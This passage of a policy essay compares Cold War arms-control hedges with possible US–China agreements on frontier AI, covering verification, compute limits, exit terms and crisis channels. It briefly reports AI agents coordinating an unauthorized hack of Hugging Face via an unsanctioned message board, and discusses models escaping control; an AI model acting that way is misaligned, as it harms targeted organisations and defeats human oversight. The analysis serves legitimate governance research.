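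Other Chinese writers put more weight on lasting institutions than on a grand bargain. Fudan's assessment of the May summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomes more pragmatic discussion of it. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that contacts between officials and armed forces could do more than friendship between leaders to make stability last. The official Chinese list of results, reproduced in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), bases "strategic stability" on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Used this way, the term describes the tone of the whole relationship and has little to do with nuclear strategists' narrower concern about who could gain by attacking first.

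Wang Zhiyuan explains that reciprocity matters for the incident channel because the two sides have not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China does not want Washington to define the term alone. According to Wang, the channel is for managing incidents and does not limit the AI race itself. Wang is a commentator, not an official, but this fairly describes what the governments have announced.

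When Beall mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, the reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Soviet Union collapsed four years after the INF Treaty, but the treaty was at most a small part of the reason, and the reply was one person's quip, reported by an American advocate. Still, it points to a problem for McGuire's plan. An American reader sees the INF Treaty as a case of a weaker rival sensibly accepting its position, but a Chinese official may remember it as a step by a leader who kept making concessions until his country collapsed.

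### Hotlines and diseases

Some comparisons concern accidents rather than weapons. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the planned incident channel to the nuclear hotline. The original hotline was a teleprinter link that let American and Soviet leaders exchange written messages in a crisis, and they could decide for themselves when a situation was serious enough to use it. An AI channel meant for prompt alerts needs agreed thresholds, because engineers at a company will probably be the first to notice that a model has escaped its controls.

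A much less famous agreement from 1971 is a closer match than the hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion that might risk war, and of unidentified objects on their warning systems. The agreement limited no weapons, but it gave both sides a specific duty to report, which the published statements on the AI channel do not yet contain.

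Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments should start talking before they need to. Shultz argued much the same in 1983, and the institute's center on strategic stability is named partly after him. The history only partly supports this argument, since the Geneva missile talks did little to keep either side from misreading an exercise like Able Archer.

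Y. Tony Yang (2026) compares AI risk to disease in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The disease comparison fits one feature of the problem better than arms control does. A missile stays under the control of the state that built it, but an outbreak can start by accident and harm the country where it began, and so can an AI system that copies itself or a cyberattack that spreads.

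Disease control also offers a Cold War success. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, later ran the intensified program, which relied heavily on Soviet vaccine, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated. But during the same years the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Even sincere cooperation against disease therefore needs a hedge, as missile negotiations do.

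The comparison also raises the problem of late reporting. International health rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The dispute over how quickly China disclosed the first COVID-19 cases suggests that a duty to report is weakest when reporting would be embarrassing. An AI lab or its government would also be tempted to delay.

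### The missing NATO decision

Writers on AI strategy almost never mention the 1979 decision or the Harmel Report. Beall mentions neither. McGuire's list of treaties omits the decision but includes SALT II, signed six months before it, and the INF Treaty, which followed from it. Hendrycks and colleagues build on mutual assured destruction. Goldstein and Salib's conditional threat is closest to NATO's approach, but it concerns trade.

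One likely reason writers on AI strategy cite Reagan and mutual assured destruction more than the 1979 decision is that American readers know them better. The 1979 decision was a compromise among ministers over numbers, basing and wording. It is also harder to turn into a slogan, because NATO's threat to deploy missiles did not stop the SS-20 buildup, several allies hesitated, and the INF Treaty came only after Gorbachev took power. A writer who wants to show that strength makes rivals negotiate can do so more briefly by starting with Reagan.

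That shorter story leaves out how NATO combined a threat with an offer before it knew whether either would work, which is the part most relevant to current policy. It also leaves out the allies. US chip controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The Dutch government was among the most reluctant members of NATO in 1979, and a China policy that ignored its interests today could meet similar reluctance.

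Academic writing uses a wider range of precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, finds that researchers use nuclear history to discuss the early control of a new technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. It defends the practice despite the differences between nuclear technology and AI, arguing that old cases can provide concepts, show failures to avoid, and make radical proposals seem legitimate.

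The last of these uses deserves some suspicion. A proposal to inspect a rival's data centers sounds less fanciful to a senator who knows that Soviet inspectors once stood outside an American missile plant. The precedent is persuasive, but it isn't evidence that inspectors could find what they were looking for in a data center. The same is true of McGuire's treaties and Beall's missile crisis. These precedents show which lessons American writers expect their readers to accept, and a reader in Beijing may draw different ones from the same events.

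## Where frontier AI differs from Cold War missiles

The Cold War hedges depended on two conditions. Arming had to leave a country safer if its rival turned out to be insincere, and each side had to be able to notice cheating before it did serious harm. A difference between frontier AI and missiles makes the Cold War model unworkable only if it removes one of these conditions. Other differences change the terms, such as what the two sides would count, how long a deadline could be, and whom an agreement would have to bind.

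| | Intermediate-range missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong without an order | Accident or false alarm | The same, and a model may act against its makers' wishes |
| What a treaty could destroy | Missiles and launchers | Chips and data centers, but not copied models or know-how |
| What outsiders can see | Bases, factories and test flights | Data centers and their power supply, but not what they compute |
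| Time for a major change | Years | Months |
| Who builds it | Government factories and contractors | Private companies with ordinary customers |
| How long a lead lasts | A few years | Unknown |

### When the arming track is the danger

A Pershing II did nothing until a crew launched it. People might have launched one on a false alarm, a danger the war scare illustrates, but the missile could not leave its base on its own or copy itself.

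A more capable AI model may do things that its makers did not intend. In 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) against recursive self-improvement (AI models building better AI models) without human oversight, because it is uncertain whether models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their makers intend.

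*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, also gives a reason not to race. People who want the United States to build it first assume that it could overwhelm a great power's armed forces. If so, a country that lost control of its own superintelligence would face something able to overwhelm its military. Racing would also leave less time to develop ways of controlling superintelligence.

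Current models are probably not that dangerous. METR staff who saw Anthropic's private data agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

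The original payoff table can show how much such a danger would matter. Suppose it lowers the payoffs of both arming policies by 2 points each. On the scale used earlier for accidental war, that is a two-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that lowers the payoff by 1,000 points.

| Policy | Rival sincere | Rival insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 1 | 2 |
| Restrain only | 9 | 0 |
| Hedge | 5 | 1 |

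With *p* as the chance that the rival is sincere, the expected scores are:

- Arm only: *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*
- Restrain only: 9*p*
- Hedge: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

At *p* = 0.2 all three policies score 1.8. Arming alone is best below that value and restraint is best above it, so there is no longer a range in which the hedge is best.

Besides relying on invented scores, this result assumes that arming means building more capable models and that negotiating does nothing to make them safer. If the negotiating track halved the danger, the hedge would lose only one point and would be the best policy for any *p* between 0 and 0.4.

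The calculation also assumes that the rival's own AI adds no danger, so American restraint removes the risk completely. But an insincere rival would keep building, and its models might escape too. If one such program is enough to create the whole danger and a second adds nothing, restraint scores −2 instead of 0 against an insincere rival, and the hedge is again best between 0.2 and about 0.43. If each country's program instead adds a separate danger of the same size, every policy loses 2 points from its original score against an insincere rival, and all three tie again at 0.2.

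The risk of losing control of AI can make the Cold War model a poor guide, but only if that risk is large and American restraint would remove much of it. Someone who expects China to build the same systems a few months later has less reason to think restraint would help.

### Model weights cannot be cut up

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched crews destroy missiles and could later check that no new ones had appeared. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists mainly of its weights, which are files of numbers set during training. Anyone who has these files can easily copy them, so a government that promised to delete a model would have difficulty proving that no copy remained. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the difficulty of proving such negative claims among the main obstacles to checking AI agreements.

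An agreement can't erase the knowledge of how to build frontier AI, but the same was true of missiles. Russian engineers still knew how to build the kind of missiles the INF Treaty banned, and Russia was deploying a new one by 2017. Destroying the old missiles was worthwhile anyway because replacing them took factories, money and years.

The closest AI equivalent to the factories is computing hardware. A model's weights can't run without chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that several proposals therefore treat chips much as nuclear agreements treat fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Inspectors could count chips and data centers even though they could not count copies of a model.

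Enforcing a limit on AI chips would be harder than enforcing a ban on missiles. After 1991, finding a single SS-20 would have proved a violation, but finding an AI chip would not, because businesses use the same chips for ordinary work. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology built on computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against a treaty that caps AI as a whole, but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs, which only a few organizations can carry out.

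Counting chips could also miss gains in capability, because more efficient training produces a more capable model from the same chips. The 1972 freeze on launchers similarly missed warheads, and putting several on each missile made the same silos more destructive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that this one does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore not restrict progress in that stage.

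Because of these problems, a hedge on AI would require both sides to monitor the hardware indefinitely and revise what they count, rather than destroy a class of weapon once and check that it stayed gone.

### Declared training runs and Daley's warnings

Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, tests the idea of verification on a deliberately demanding example. In it, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring.

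Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large data centers to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical body would compare selected records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and could ask for access to a site if the records did not match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The agreement would give each side warning without limiting how capable the models became. Daley assumes that both governments want this warning enough to accept some monitoring.

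Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspections that prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Missile silos have only one purpose, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to look inside to find out which. A large data center falls between the two because it is easy to see but may serve commercial products, permitted research and secret military work at the same time. To confirm that a training run stayed under the limit, monitors might want to know how the chips connect, how busy they are, and what the network traffic looks like. They would also learn from this how quickly the country could mobilize computing power and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

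Daley also warns that better monitoring enables better spying. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a set of records can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The records would last, so a government would have to consider what a rival's future AI could learn from them.

Daley also warns that politicians decide how much verification is enough. In the debates over a full nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on geology and engineering, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. An AI agreement would raise similar disputes about how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to catch, and how to add up the computing in a run spread across several sites.

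Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. When a country restricts access because it fears spying, the other side becomes less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying, so a better sensor can make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley proposes two ways to slow this cycle. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collect. Experts should also test possible cheating methods before negotiating positions become fixed, under rules that both sides accept. Scientists did similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades.

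Engineers may be able to solve part of the problem. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a "Glass Perimeter", a scheme for rivals who will never trust each other's chips but can agree to physical inspection. Data would pass between them as light through a splitter with no electronics, so neither side would have to connect its machines to the other's. This would make tampering harder, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

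Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks less likely now than it did in 2024. The companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public and could use the same data centers for both.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that missile inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from a similar permitted missile by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test yet shows what harm an AI model could do. An inspector might confirm how much computation a training run used and still not know whether the resulting model was dangerous.

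Late detection would be more damaging than any of this. The United States could spend six years getting the Krasnoyarsk radar dismantled because the radar never entered service. Monitors who discovered a forbidden training run after the developer had finished and copied the model would be too late to prevent the breach. Verification problems would defeat a hedge if a small hidden run could produce a decisive result, but they only change its terms as long as the runs that matter are big and slow enough to catch in progress.

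### Four years or a few months

NATO approved its missiles in December 1979 and received the first ones in November 1983. The Soviet Union deployed many more SS-20s during those years, but the weapon itself changed little, so NATO's original plan still made sense when its missiles arrived.

AI models change much faster than Cold War missiles did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can probably complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a rating of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not use its tasks to reliably measure ratings above 16 hours. These figures do not mean that a model can work alone for that long or do a professional's whole job. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have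 clear measures of success, and models do worse on messier work.

In METR's first estimate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the later data, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models. Over four years, the length of NATO's schedule, the slower rate would multiply task length by more than 100 and the faster one by more than 10,000. Neither number is a sensible forecast, but both show how little a government could know in advance about the systems it would have at the end of such a schedule.

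The pace of AI development may still be rising. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR describes an investigation inside the company and gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The uncertainty is large. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

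The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Both companies may have gotten the same one-time boost from training models to reason, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, the acceleration may not continue.

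OpenAI's data are some evidence against this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The measure covers models before reinforcement learning, so training them to reason cannot directly explain the change. But the data come from one company, and better text prediction does not predictably lead to more useful work.

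Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations put the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

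Naam's evidence is a good reason not to plan around superintelligence arriving on a particular date. But a four-year timetable would still be too long, because even the slower estimates allow for several generations of models in that time. A promise to build a certain system unless the rival accepts limits could be out of date before the deadline.

Diplomacy might struggle to keep up with AI. SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate. The 1963 test ban was signed less than two months after Kennedy's speech at American University, but five years of earlier talks had already shown which tests each side could detect. A hedge on AI therefore needs shorter deadlines and more preparation before a political opening appears.

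### Companies, open weights and copied abilities

Governments owned the Cold War missiles and decided when to deploy them, whereas private companies now make many of the equivalent decisions about AI. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that competing companies may give too little weight to national interests.

Private ownership also makes it harder to know who is ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Mowshowitz also quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell. McGuire's estimate that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead of China's is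 therefore much less certain than a satellite count of silos. Comparisons of public models can be wrong in either direction, because both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

Governments can still bind companies by law, as they do with export controls, and Daley's example depends on their doing so. The Cold War also had powerful manufacturers. Soviet missile designers and factories pushed hard for the SS-20, but the state was able to order it destroyed.

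Open-weight models are harder to control than missiles. Some developers, including leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall a model after that. Distillation spreads abilities even when a company keeps its weights secret, because a rival can train its own model on the stronger model's answers. An agreement between two governments could not reverse either process. The INF Treaty had a milder version of this problem, since it did not bind China, which built many missiles of the banned type.

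But open weights only spread models that already exist. Developing the next frontier model still takes many chips, and so does running a copied model for millions of users. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that China's shortage of computing power would keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A limit would have to apply before developers release a model and eventually cover more than two countries. These are serious changes to the terms, but a hedge aimed at the next generation of models is still possible.

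### Whether an AI lead would last

The United States put its first land-based missiles with multiple warheads on alert in 1970, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1974. Having such missiles first did not help American engineers build the next generation faster. AI might be different, because a company with better models can use them to develop even better ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how strong this effect already is at Anthropic. Cotra treats overall progress as the product of the computing power used in training and how efficiently researchers use it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the pace of overall progress.

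Improving efficiency takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so the rate of improvement depends on the square root of each. Without more experiments, researchers' work would have to speed up four to nine times to make efficiency improve two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This model is rough, and people often misjudge their own productivity, but it explains how a small lead could grow.

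A lead of a given number of months is a bigger advantage when AI progresses faster. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a six-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's can. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.3 times as long.

Followers may also be able to keep up. Delaney notes that a country might steal a model's weights well into a period of rapid progress. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project and concludes that even with wartime security, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Open weights and distillation also help followers. Critics therefore cannot fully maintain both that AI will spread everywhere and that one country will keep it to itself.

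The comparison with missiles would fail only if a lasting lead in AI were also militarily decisive. According to Katzke and Futerman, that would require a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one, and a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could reliably disable every weapon, because governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. Delaney's argument is probably the best reason to think a lead in AI would not leave a rival great power helpless, although nobody can test it in advance.

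### Which differences defeat the hedge

A hedge is harder to design for AI than for missiles because the two differ in what each side can count, how quickly the technology changes and who builds it, but the reasons for hedging remain. Two other differences are more serious. Countries could lose control of AI, which makes an arms buildup more dangerous, but one country could also gain a decisive lead, which makes it more dangerous to be the only one that holds back.

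Suppose that arming still lowers the score by 2 points because of the risk of losing control, and that the rival's AI adds no such risk. But restraint against an insincere rival now scores −10 instead of 0, because the rival would gain a permanent advantage. The expected score for restraint becomes 9*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 19*p* − 10. The hedge is the best policy for any *p* between 0.2 and about 0.73, a wider range than in the original example.

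The hedge may be weaker than it looks, because the case for it assumes that a government can keep arming without provoking an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state might strike data centers if it expected a rival's superintelligence to end its security. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks of this kind would delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney reaches that figure by multiplying three personal judgments: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

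Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that rivals could cooperate, because they would be in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. In the payoff table, too, restraint scores highest with a sincere rival. But a government that believed it could win the race and safely control the result might prefer winning to mutual restraint. It would then have little reason to negotiate sincerely, however good the verification was.

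## Which parts of the Cold War hedges could be used for AI

Washington could reuse parts of the Cold War hedges in its AI policy toward China. The most promising are readiness to resume a banned activity, clear terms for leaving an agreement, a threat with a deadline, and channels for warnings in a crisis. Writers on AI have already proposed versions of most of these, but the idea of using a threat with a deadline, as NATO did, is mainly an inference from the history.

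### Readiness to resume

An AI version of the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list would accompany a limit on the largest training runs. The United States would maintain a strong research program below the limit, keep its laboratories interesting enough to retain good researchers, have chips it could switch to a large run within a stated time, and closely monitor Chinese data centers. This AI version is an inference from the 1963 record.

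Some of this readiness would cost less than it did in 1963. The facilities on Johnston Island earned nothing between tests, whereas companies can use their chips to serve customers until a government needs them for something else. Engineers' skills would probably deteriorate faster than the hardware. They learn to run a training job across hundreds of thousands of chips by doing it, and a limit on such training would end that practice. In 1969 the United States gave up its yearly test exercises and its ability to resume testing quickly at the same time.

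A restart drill could slow that decay, as Barry Hannah's proposed rehearsal would have for underground tests. A company would move an agreed number of chips from customers to a training job, run it for a day, and stop well below the limit. Congress would then have a measured restart time instead of a rating of "adequate". Because a drill could look like the start of a breach, Washington would have to tell Beijing about it beforehand.

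Too much readiness causes a different problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it advances partly by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up sooner:

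| Months since the pause began | Months a secret program needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The less time there is to respond, the more both countries must spend on monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. In Gan's example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than they would gain from the pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement never becomes worthwhile unless monitoring gets cheaper. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The rise in monitoring costs is more reliable, since a bigger stock of chips gives a cheater a faster start.

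Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the same worry to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under that plan, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, runaway progress would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A country that feared a rival's secret program would then be tempted to start first.

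The danger may be smaller for an early, short pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a laboratory with more chips passes through the later, riskier stages faster after a pause, and that this can reduce total risk if the pause comes early enough. That result assumes risk rises only in proportion to speed.

These models suggest that an agreement should set a maximum for each country's reserve as well as a minimum. Forethought leans toward a stronger version, in which governments first stop the growth of hardware and let software improve slowly. Adding chips later would be much easier than destroying them. The drawback is that better software can leak to hidden projects.

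A reserve also deters cheating only if the government would really use it. In Gan's model, restarting after a rival cheats is worthwhile if

(1 − *b*)*V* > *c* + (*b* − *a*)*Y*

Here *a* is the chance of catastrophe if only the rival advances, and *b* is the chance if both do. *V* is the strategic position that restarting would recover, *c* is the extra cost of development, and *Y* is everything else the country would lose in a catastrophe. With Gan's values (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.4, *V* = 2, *c* = 0.6 and *Y* = 1), the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat to restart is believable. If *b* were 0.8 with the other values unchanged, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 1.2, and a sensible government would not restart. So when both governments think a race is more dangerous, they need the agreement more but can rely less on a threat to resume racing.

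### Exit terms

Treaties usually set out how a dissatisfied country can leave, but they rarely include criteria for judging whether they have achieved their purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had succeeded.

Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, signed by China and the NATO countries, and recommends these terms:

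- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. They must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
- The members must approve the conditions. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A member may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

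The conditions would be settled later because nobody can yet say how much safety research is enough. An end date would be easy to check, but reaching it would be little evidence that AI had become safer. Expert judgments of progress would reflect the danger more accurately, but governments could dispute them. Finke borrows the two-stage design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments promised research before they agreed on binding limits. Because AI changes much faster, Finke would impose the limits at once.

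The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have about that long to react. For comparison, the 1991 START treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START required three. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

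*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must help others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. This would make withdrawal safer for everyone else, but a government might refuse to join an agreement it could leave only by giving up its AI industry. Finke also warns that a country with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

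For an agreement between Washington and Beijing, the shorter terms look more realistic. A limit on AI will probably need revising within five years, and the 1972 freeze on missile launchers shows that restraint can continue past an expiry date if both sides still prefer it. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the agreement to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare, which could start a race. Also, a country that wanted to leave after five years would only have to reject every proposed condition. NATO dealt with a similar problem in 1979 by making deployment the default if talks stalled. An AI agreement could instead make restraint the default by renewing automatically for a few months at a time while talks continued, although this too is an inference from the history, not part of Finke's proposal.

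### A threat with a date

For AI, the United States has several possible equivalents of NATO's 1983 deployment date, and each has a weakness that NATO's missiles did not.

Washington could tie the threat to the opening of a large new data center. American companies would begin training models above a certain limit on that date unless China accepted the same limit. China could watch the construction by satellite, so it would have good reason to believe the capacity was coming. But it would also expect the companies to train the models whatever it did. The threat would give China a reason to comply only if complying would prevent the training, so Washington would first need the legal power to hold its own companies back.

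The US government already controls chip exports and could announce that it would tighten them on a certain date. One obstacle is its own policy, since American officials kept the controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Beijing may also expect Washington to back down because the chipmaker Nvidia has successfully lobbied against controls on its products, as Forethought points out. The new restrictions in November are evidence that Washington would follow through. Deadlines between the two governments also tend to move. They discussed extending the trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur during the same round of talks as their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

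The most believable option may be a short American restraint that lapses unless China matches it. Eisenhower's one-year halt to nuclear tests in 1958, which the Soviet Union soon joined, is a partial precedent. An AI version might last three months, and Washington could carry out its threat to end the restraint by not renewing it. The 1958 case also shows the danger, because the Soviet Union prepared its next tests while the talks continued. The United States would need enough monitoring to notice similar preparations by China, and a lead long enough to absorb a three-month delay.

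*AI 2040* relies on a far more drastic threat. Each country would put nearly all its data centers within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's after a breach. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. One possible remedy Forethought mentions is to let AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. The false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983 is a strong argument against this.

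Critics also find the plan's politics underdeveloped. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no real procedures for making decisions. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

### Warning and crisis channels

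A warning channel is the easiest part of the Cold War model to adopt because neither country has to give up any AI capability. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the planned dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. These measures have no means of enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. The channel therefore avoids most of the verification problems of a limit on training, but it would not slow a race.

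The nuclear hotline is a good precedent for giving leaders a fast way to communicate in a crisis. Before it was set up in 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the runner would not stop "to chat on the way with some girl". According to Lawfare, leaders later used the hotline to try to calm several crises, including the 1967 Six-Day War.

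The most detailed proposals come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes papers by two participants. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar red lines, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. A country could use the hotline to explain that a strange cyber operation was an accident, or to say that it was still investigating. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

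The institute behind Kelly and colleagues' call for early talks also has a project to build a more resilient global communications system. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, describes regular talks in which officials could agree on definitions, share information routinely, set rules for notification, and review incidents afterward. Company representatives would also take part. The talks would be modeled on a regular forum in which the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea.

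Beijing may not answer a crisis call in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A faster phone line would not shorten that delay, but the two governments could authorize technical staff in advance to acknowledge an alert and send a short list of facts while leaders decided on the political reply. This idea is an inference from the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which created a duty to notify. A government could still use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so each side would need its own intelligence to check the other's account.

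Americans also disagree about where the talks should lead. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes using them to discuss slowing frontier AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against drifting into enforceable limits, arguing that these would let other countries catch up. The 1963 test ban came from its own long negotiations, not from the hotline, and a warning channel can be worth having whether or not limits follow.

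### A hypothetical agreement and a suspected breach

The following agreement combines these parts. Its numbers are invented, except that the notice period follows Finke.

- **Limit:** Neither country may use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model.
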